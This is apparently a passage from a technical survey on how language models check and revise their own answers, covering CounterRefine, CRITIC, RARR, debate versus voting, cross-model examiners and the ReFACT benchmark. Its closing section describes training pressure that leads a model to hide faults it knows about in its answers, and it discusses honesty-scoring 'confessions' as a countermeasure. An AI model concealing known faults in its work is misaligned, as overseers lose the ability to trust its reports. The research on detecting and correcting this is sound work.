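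A developer who already suspects a particular influence, such as the user's stated opinion, can use a simpler check that needs no training: delete the opinion from the prompt, ask again in a new conversation, and compare the two answers. This takes one extra call and doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Training is more useful when nobody knows in advance which part of a long prompt swayed the answer, because the developer can then use the model's reasoning to find what to remove.

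## Searching for evidence about the draft answer: CounterRefine

Even if a model can name the evidence that would change its conclusion, it still needs a way to find that evidence. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a system that does this for short factual questions. The system answers from web search results, searches again with that answer in the query, and then keeps or replaces the answer.

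### Draft, search again, keep or revise

CounterRefine works in four steps:

1. It searches for the question and takes up to five snippets of web text. A model writes a short answer from them.
2. It searches again with up to three queries: the question alone, the question followed by the draft answer in quotation marks, and, if the question is about a person, place, date or number, the draft answer alone. Each query adds up to five snippets.
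3. The same model reads the question, the draft and all the snippets. It outputs KEEP or REVISE, a short answer, and one snippet as evidence.
4. If the output is KEEP, the draft goes to the user unchanged. If it is REVISE, the new answer replaces the draft only if it passes six fixed rules, which act as a gate.

One question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The draft answer was Collin Roesler. The second search found a list entry naming Annick Bricaud as the 2018 winner, and the model correctly changed its answer to Bricaud.

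Four of the rules check the form of the revised answer. They reject a revision that is empty or repeats the draft, answers a yes/no question with something other than yes or no, gives a long clause instead of a name, or lacks a date or number when the question asks for one. The other two require the model to cite a snippet that shares enough words with the revised answer. "Annick Bricaud" passes because the list entry contains the name. But the rules don't check whether the snippet answers the user's question. They also don't compare the snippet with the search results, so a revision based on a misquoted page could pass.

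### 180 repairs and eight harms

Huang and Deng compared CounterRefine with a baseline that stops after the first step. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 300 questions from HotpotQA.

| Questions and model | Right, first search only | Right, CounterRefine |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 67.7% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-5 | 67.3% | 73.1% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 74.0% |
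| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71.0% |

In the Claude run on SimpleQA, the system changed 5.6% of answers, or about 242. Of these changes, 180 raised the benchmark's automatic grade from "incorrect" or "not attempted" to "correct", 8 lowered it from "correct", and the other 54 or so didn't affect it. About 2,756 drafts were correct and 1,570 were not, so the repair rate was about 11.5% and the damage rate about 0.3%. At those rates, the check would raise accuracy if more than about 2.5% of drafts were wrong.

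At least one repair made a vague answer specific rather than correcting a false one. When asked what year the politician Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry joined the Muslim League, the model first answered "1940s" and then "1942". What counts as a harm also depends on the grader. In one case, the grader marked the draft answer "1920" correct even though the question asked for the day, month and year of a Colombian town's founding.

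The GPT-5 results on SimpleQA need more caution. SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The second share can't be lower than the first, so F1 can't be either. Yet Huang and Deng report an F1 of 58.6% with 67.3% of all questions correct for the baseline, and an F1 of 72.1% with 73.1% correct for CounterRefine. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, though the Claude figures are consistent.

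In its summary, CounterRefine also claims a lead of roughly 40 points over GPT-5.4's one-shot score. The baseline already beat that score by about 34 points, so most of the lead doesn't come from checking the draft.

### What produces the gain

CounterRefine reads more snippets than the baseline, makes a second model call, puts the draft in its queries, applies the gate, and tidies accepted revisions, for example by reducing a date to its year. Neither the SimpleQA comparison nor the HotpotQA results isolate the effect of any one of these differences. On HotpotQA, exact matches rose by 3 to 4 points, but a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words rose by only 1.3 to 2.1. Replacing a completely wrong answer with a right one raises both scores equally, so part of the gain probably came from correcting answers that were already partly right.

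Despite its name, CounterRefine doesn't search specifically for contrary evidence. A query that contains the draft may well favour pages that agree with it. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier system for researching and editing a model's text, found this problem. In one example, the text claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that agreed, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina. CounterRefine reduces this risk by also searching for the question alone. A bias towards the draft could help explain why CounterRefine turns so few right answers into wrong ones.

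A system may not need to revise the draft at all. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 25,870 questions from memory and then revise each answer using Wikipedia passages. They also had it write a fresh answer from the same passages without seeing the draft. With one search method, a selector trained to choose between the draft and the revision picked a correct answer 55.0% of the time. Choosing between the draft and the fresh answer raised this to 57.1%. The advantage was about two points with all three search methods, and at least four with another model, OLMo 3 7B. Letting the selector choose the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate than its revisions overall, but they were more often right when the draft was wrong. This fits the finding from Chain-of-Verification that a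 check works better when the model can't see the draft.

Each CounterRefine result comes from a single run, and search results can change from day to day. A split of 180 to 8 is too uneven to be chance, but the size of the gain is less certain. On 100-question samples of SimpleQA, the gains were 10 points with Claude and 14 with GPT-5, more than twice the gains on the full set. Huang and Deng also developed the system on samples from the benchmark, so its rules may suit those questions better than others.

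### What a cautious gate gives up

CounterRefine leaves about 88% of wrong drafts wrong. Sometimes the search doesn't find the answer, and sometimes it does but the model still keeps the draft. The gate can also reject a correct revision, for example if the cited snippet expresses the answer in different words.

CRITIC, an earlier system, has no comparable set of fixed rules. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had models search Google for evidence about a draft, criticise the draft and rewrite it, for up to three rounds. They also ran a version without search, in which the model wrote its own evidence, and a version with search that corrected only the wrong drafts. Comparing the two search versions gives approximate repair and damage rates. These are the results for ChatGPT on 500 questions from each set:

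| Questions | Draft right | Checked without search | Checked with search | Repair rate with search | Damage rate with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous search queries) | 52% | 55% | 62% | 37% | 15% |
| TriviaQA | 73% | 74% | 75% | 30% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | 33% | 33% | 40% | 17% | 12% |

CRITIC repairs more wrong answers than CounterRefine, but it also damages far more right ones. The comparison is rough, partly because CounterRefine's drafts had already used search, which probably removed the easiest errors. Still, the rates show that CounterRefine's caution is more useful when fewer drafts are wrong. If 36% of drafts are wrong, CRITIC's TriviaQA rates would raise accuracy by 5.6 points and CounterRefine's by 4. If only 10% are wrong, CRITIC's rates would lower accuracy by about 4 points, while CounterRefine's would still raise it by almost 1.

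RARR limits revisions in another way. It writes questions about a passage, searches for each one, and edits the passage only if the evidence implies a different answer than the passage does. It rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the passage. Gao and colleagues report that the edits preserved the passage's intent at least 90% of the time, compared with 6 to 40% for two other systems. But limiting the edits also made the improvement smaller. For one set of factual passages, the share of sentences fully supported by the cited evidence rose only from 35% to 43%. RARR also tends to keep claims it finds no support for, including invented ones.

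Kashani Motlagh and colleagues measured caution more directly by changing the instructions while keeping the drafts and evidence the same. They told Llama either to keep its draft unless the evidence clearly supported another answer (the cautious prompt) or to choose the best-supported answer (the neutral prompt). They also trained a gate to predict, before the revision, whether revising would repair or damage the draft. The table shows results for one of the three search methods, with rates calculated from the published scores. The drafts were correct 47.4% of the time.

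| Revision method | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 18.7% | 9.5% | 52.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 17.7% | 6.4% | 53.7% |
| Cautious prompt and trained gate | 17.0% | 3.0% | 54.9% |

Here, revising more cautiously lost few repairs and prevented much more damage, but the trained gate needed about 135,000 questions with known answers. Using Llama's own reply about whether its draft was true as the gate scored less than 0.1 points better than always revising.

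### Search against memory on the same answers

The CRITIC table also compares checking with search to closed-book checking. Averaged over the three sets, the check raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 6.7 points with search and 1.5 points without it. For text-davinci-003, an older model, accuracy rose by 5.4 points with search and fell slightly without it.

A similar pattern appears with newer models. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on more than 500 chemistry and materials prompts. In one check, the models criticised and revised their own answers. Another used Chain-of-Verification, and a third compared claims with scientific databases and gave the model the correct value when there was a mismatch.

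The database check reduced the error rate among the molecular formulas given from 22% to 4%. Self-criticism changed that rate by at most one percentage point. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), self-criticism repaired 35 answers and damaged 55. Chain-of-Verification didn't solve the problem for any kind of claim.

However, the benefit depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-235B's formula error rate fell from 46% to 1%, but GPT-5.5's was only 1% to begin with. The benefit also depended on whether the database check detected the error. The model corrected 80 to 97% of the wrong claims that the check flagged, but the check flagged only 19% of wrong formation energies, compared with 82% of wrong formulas. The error rate for formation energies therefore fell only from 31% to 24%.

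Open web search is less reliable than a database that holds the right value. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims already checked by the website PolitiFact. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries raised their average score across verdict categories (macro F1) by 233%. PolitiFact's verdicts were also the answer key, so the result mainly shows how much worse a check can perform when it fails to find the right page.

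### When the sources are wrong or disagree

A search can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one even when the sources it finds are accurate. Llama correctly answered that the Golden State Warriors won their first championship in 1947, but the search returned passages about the team's 2015–2018 seasons, and Llama changed its answer to 2015. With the cautious prompt, Kashani Motlagh and colleagues found that revision made 17 to 21% of right drafts wrong when no passage contained an accepted answer, and 2 to 3% when at least three did.

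Requiring evidence for a revision doesn't prevent most of these errors. In 78 to 86% of the damaged cases, the new answer appeared in the retrieved text, so a rule like CounterRefine's word-overlap test would probably have accepted many of these revisions. CounterRefine's own harmful revisions follow the same pattern. In one case, the question was who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg Chief Justice of India. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but the system replaced him with Indira Gandhi because a snippet described her government as being behind the promotion.

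A source can also be wrong. CounterRefine changed the boxer Manny Pacquiao's wedding date from 1999 to 2000 because of an unreliable timeline. The prompt requires strong support for a revision, but the gate needs only one snippet that contains the new answer, even if all the others support the draft. RARR processes snippets one at a time, so when two conflict, the later one can undo an edit based on the earlier one.

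Models may also trust a source simply because a tool supplied it. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 5 adopted a false claim from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 in a repeat four days later. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used it in all 144 conversations and always answered correctly.

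Sometimes two sources disagree because they report different kinds of values. Polat and colleagues checked band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, against a database of calculated values. The check flagged 116 answers as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values, which are typically higher than the calculated ones. A system that automatically changed those 107 answers to match the database would have replaced measurements with less accurate calculations. They recommend recording in advance which kind of value each source gives, and accepting an answer that matches either kind.

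## Separating the checker from the answerer

CounterRefine gives the checker new information, but the same model still judges its own draft. A developer can separate the checker from the answerer by presenting the draft in the prompt as the user's answer, having agents argue for answers that the model didn't choose, or using a different model to do the checking. Training can also reward a model for admitting faults, separately from the reward for its answer.

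### Presenting the draft as the user's answer

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested how much this label affects the model's confidence. They put an answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU in either the model's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

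To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

*calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|*

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in band *b*, and *N* is the total. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better for both measures. The table gives averages for the six models.

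| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | Calibration error, own → user's | Brier score, own → user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 16 points | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.30 → 0.21 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 0.50 → 0.24 | 0.43 → 0.18 |

The models gave the user's answers lower confidence, whereas deference to users would have raised it. The gap also appeared on three sets of questions without listed options (8 to 20 points on average) and in GPT-5.2 (8 to 22 points). This fits the latitude trials by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma's tendency to stick with a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

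The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. The main test presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them. With so many wrong answers, anything that lowers confidence in all of them will improve calibration. A program that gave every option 25% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.19, about as good as the best average in the table, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

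Both Qwen3 models did better than that on the word scale, with Brier scores of about 0.06 for the user's answers. Scores that low are possible only if the models' confidence separated right options from wrong ones well. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report whether changing the label improved this separation or only lowered the confidence scores. The label also wasn't the only difference, because the percentage and word-scale prompts asked about "your answer" under one label and "the answer" under the other.

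Relabelling the draft is still worth trying, since it adds no calls to a check that already asks for confidence. Real drafts are right more than a quarter of the time, so a developer would need to test the method on them and choose a new threshold for withholding answers. With the old threshold, the system could just withhold more answers, both right and wrong.

### Errors that a model corrects only for the user

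The label can also affect whether a model corrects a mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts a wrong answer to a question such as 1 + 1 either at the start of the model's reply or in the user's message. In one example, the model stopped after "The answer is 3" when that sentence was in its own reply, but replied that the answer was 2 when it was in the user's message.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

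*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)*

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the easiest questions correctly when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without extended reasoning, on questions ranging from simple counting to multi-step mathematics problems.

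Checking a draft is easier than these figures suggest. When the error was in the model's own reply, the model wasn't prompted to check it and was continuing text that already looked finished. When the error was in the user's message, the model began a new reply, as a checker reviewing a finished draft always does. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of starting a new reply.

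Planted errors are also easier to correct than real ones. Tsui took real errors from three small models and showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer only 4 to 11% of the time, so they could have corrected some of their mistakes, but most remained uncorrected even when attributed to the user. If one draft in five is wrong and a review corrects 8% of those, the review lowers accuracy when it also makes more than 2% of the right drafts wrong.

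Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. However, "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. Like Hills's examples, the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't be used to measure a damage rate.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. In five ordinary instruction-training sets, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, although nearly all the examples were not about mathematics. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot, so the blind spot is probably a smaller problem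 for the leading models of 2026. The results for GPT-5.2 suggest the label still affects confidence in newer models.

### Arguing for answers the model did not choose

A new label doesn't stop a model from favouring the same wrong answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions seven times and took a vote, about 40% of the remaining errors came from questions where at least six samples gave the same wrong answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, report this figure and propose Counterfactual Multi-Agent Debate as a remedy. In this method, the model has to argue for several answers, including ones it would never have chosen:

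1. The system picks a set of possible answers, using the listed options or samples from the model.
2. For each answer, an agent explains why that answer is right.
3. A critic tries to persuade each agent that its answer is wrong, and the agent defends it.
4. A judge reads all the exchanges and chooses an answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo plays every role. In one example, the question is where someone would store fabric in their own home, and the options include a sewing room and a tailor shop. The agent assigned to the tailor shop argues that tailors keep many fabrics in stock. After the critic objects, this agent concedes that a sewing room is the better choice, despite its instruction to defend the tailor shop. The judge also chooses the sewing room.

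The table compares this method with step-by-step prompting, a vote among several samples, and the best rival method on each set. HoVer consists of claims that take several steps to verify. The first three rows give F1 averaged over the "true" and "false" classes, and the other two give accuracy.

| Questions | Step by step | Vote | Best rival | Preset stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, three steps | 61.1% | 63.4% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
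| HoVer, four steps | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.8% | 63.6% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 78.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

Preset stances did best on every set, but led the best rival by only 1 to 3 points. The lead was four questions on CosmosQA and six on CommonsenseQA, out of 300 each. On the three yes/no sets, the method beat a vote among seven samples by 3 to 4 points, which is fairly encouraging because both make seven calls per question. The method's calls (two arguments, two criticisms, two replies and a verdict) do involve more text.

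The criticism appears essential. When the judge read only the arguments for each answer, accuracy fell to 76.3% on CosmosQA and 75.0% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as or worse than step-by-step prompting. A model can write a plausible case for a false answer, so reading one case for every answer may not help the judge.

The debate often went wrong too. Fang and colleagues found that after one exchange with the critic, the agent defending the false side gave in on 37% of the three-step HoVer claims, and the agent defending the true side gave in on 20%. On the remaining 43%, the judge chose correctly about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy declined with further rounds, perhaps because the agents drifted from their assigned positions. It also declined as the number of preset answers rose from two to five, even though the right answer was always among them.

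The method is best suited to questions with a short list of possible answers. If a model consistently gets a yes/no question wrong, the alternative is still obvious. On an open question, however, the system has to find alternatives by sampling, and if every sample gives the same wrong answer, no agent will argue for the right one. Fang and colleagues tested only yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

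### Debate compared with a vote of the same size

In most research on debate, several agents instead answer independently, read one another's answers, and then keep or revise their own. The natural comparison is with a vote among the same number of independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, so the control was a vote among nine independent samples. Each score in the table is an average over the 23 models. For biographies, the score is the share of verifiable claims that the reference articles support.

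| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate was better than a single answer on most tasks, but it had no clear advantage over nine samples on any. It also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because each agent had to read the others' answers. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

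Ferreira and colleagues gave the debating agents personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA compared with debate without personas. More varied personas did somewhat less harm. At least for small models, personas don't seem to produce a better-informed second opinion.

Technical faults can also distort these comparisons. In early runs, debate scored 1.8 points lower than sampling. Some transcripts had exceeded the models' input limits, and debate matched sampling once this was fixed.

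Other recent results show little difference between debate and methods without it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its wins on some questions largely cancelled its losses on others. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that corrected their answers in isolation did at least as well as copies that debated. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.0% in isolation and 39.3% in debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

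*MADIAVE* (2025) is an exception. In its test, GPT-4o had to infer attributes that the input didn't state outright. Debate scored 87.9% and voting scored 86.7% when each method used ten calls.

These studies don't directly test preset stances, because their agents start from answers they chose themselves. But their results on ordinary debate are a good reason to repeat Fang and colleagues' experiment with current models and an equal token budget before relying on the method. A developer who wants higher accuracy today can get most of the benefit of debate more simply by sampling more answers.

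### A second model as examiner

A different model can contribute knowledge from different training, which relabelling and debate between copies can't. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of cross-examination in which one model, the examiner, questions the model that made a claim and looks for replies that contradict it. For example, if a model states that someone's birthday is 3 July, the examiner could ask for the person's star sign. The reply "Capricorn" would expose a problem even if the examiner had never heard of the person. Good questions can still miss a consistent error, because a model that had the date wrong could answer "Cancer", which fits 3 July.

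The examiner can also compare the claim with its own knowledge, but this helps only if the examiner doesn't share the answerer's false belief. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when two models have the same developer or base architecture, or are both accurate. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

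Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and the examiner, working independently, is also wrong on half of those questions. If the two pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the examiner will agree with 30 of the 100 errors and disagree with 70. If they matched only by chance, it would agree with about 17. Shared errors weaken the check considerably but don't make it useless. The examiner will also raise some false alarms.

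Models' errors can overlap much more in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A vote that includes weaker models can therefore be less accurate than the best model alone.

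These figures seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only about a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. Much of the difference arises because the 60% and 87% figures cover only questions that the models being compared got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also counted questions that Llama got right. Multiple-choice questions also make matching errors more likely, because they offer only a few wrong options, often including one that is especially tempting. A measure like Tan and colleagues' is more useful for choosing an examiner because it shows how many of the first model's errors the second would confirm.

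Forecasts from different companies' models also tend to miss in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean the errors moved together perfectly. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an event that everyone considered unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they share no false belief. Still, a second model's agreement adds less support to a forecast than a second person's might.

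### Giving the audit to another model family

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested separation on a task where every checker had the same evidence. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. A single model, the judge, read the evidence for each claim and gave a verdict. They compared this single judge with a vote of five and a procedure they call a Tribunal.

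In the Tribunal, two roles propose quotations that bear on the claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes without being told whether the proposer used it for or against the claim, so the auditor can't just repeat the proposer's interpretation. A program derives the verdict from the findings that the auditor and proposer agree on, or abstains if there are none.

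| Checker | Right verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Judge with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| Judge with 27 billion parameters, same family | 156 |
| Vote of five by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Smaller judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it reached a verdict | 195 |
| Tribunal alone | 153–164 |

The larger judge did worse mainly because it abstained more often. When used alone, the Tribunal also abstained on almost half of the claims. As a second stage, it raised the smaller judge's accuracy by 3 points, about as much as the vote did and at a similar cost.

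Replacing verdicts this way improved accuracy by 3 to 10 points across the judges tested, but it also overturned 4 to 5% of correct verdicts. For the smaller judge, this implies a repair rate of roughly 15%.

The results depended much more on which model did the auditing than on which models proposed the quotations. But a larger auditor, or one from a different family, didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. The verdicts were right 77 to 81% of the time, and their errors were no more independent of the judge's errors. This is good evidence that changing the model family doesn't automatically produce an independent reading of the same text. It is weaker evidence about closed-book checks, because the text was in the prompt and the auditor didn't have to recall a fact that the first model lacked.

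Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims. The judges and the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of claims. Nothing in the supplied text supported those verdicts, though some may have been right because a model can retain well-known claims from training.

### Recognising scientific confabulation

A separate checker must also be able to recognise a false claim. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 science questions from the Reddit forum r/AskScience, each with its best-rated answer and an altered copy. Gemma 2 made the alterations by negating a sentence or swapping a term, and human annotators kept only those that were false but plausible. In one answer about ageing, "your DNA gets copied over incorrectly" became "your RNA gets copied over incorrectly".

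In one test, the models classified single answers as containing an error or not. In another, they received the original and the altered answer together and had to identify the altered one. They were also tested on locating the error. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Altered answers flagged | Original answers flagged | Altered answer identified in a pair | Swapped term located |
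|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 60% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | 18% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 55% | 50% | 13% |

None of these models would make a good automatic filter. If 50 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, a checker with GPT-4o's rates would flag 33 of them and about 310 of the 950 right ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Llama would catch more errors but also flag more than half of the right answers.

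All four models in the table were less accurate when they saw both versions of an answer than when they judged a single answer, and Llama did no better than chance with pairs. Pairs should have been easier, because the model only had to judge which of two nearly identical answers was false. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, did improve with pairs, from 65% to 71%. Giving the models worked examples, with or without step-by-step reasoning, rarely helped them judge single answers and often made them less accurate.

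When the open models pointed to the wrong place, 61% of their choices were unrelated to the error. They often picked a prominent technical term elsewhere in the answer. This is a problem for any system that uses a checker's criticism to rewrite the draft, because the checker can be right that the answer contains an error and still make it worse by flagging a correct sentence.

Correction was harder still. GPT-4o restored the original term only 28% of the time, even when the swapped term was marked. This figure probably understates the model's knowledge, because the scoring accepted only the exact original wording.

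Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable, because three annotators who checked the same 100 samples agreed only 73% of the time on which alterations were valid. The errors are deliberate changes to text that people wrote, and a model's own confabulations may be easier or harder to spot. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. But the results show that giving the check to another model isn't enough if that model misses errors such as confusing DNA with RNA.

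### Rewarding honesty separately from the answer

A model may also have information about a fault in its answer but not report it, because training rewards answers that look good. Suppose a grader accepts a flawed answer half the time when the model reports no fault, and never when it reports one. If acceptance gives a reward of 1, the model averages 0.5 when it doesn't report the fault and 0 when it does, so training makes it less likely to report faults.

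The incentive changes if training scores the report separately. Suppose the answer earns 0.5 whatever the report contains, and an honest report earns another 1. Admitting the fault now earns 1.5, while hiding it earns 0.5. In OpenAI's "confessions", introduced in December 2025, the model answers and then reports any faults, and training scores the report's honesty separately from the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward also gave credit for accurately assessing a bad proof.

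This kind of training should work best for faults the model can detect, such as a skipped instruction or a guessed date. It is unlikely to expose errors the model makes consistently, because the model can honestly report that it found no fault. The training also depends on a grader that can recognise faults. If the grader makes the same error as the model, it will reward the model for reporting that the wrong answer is sound.
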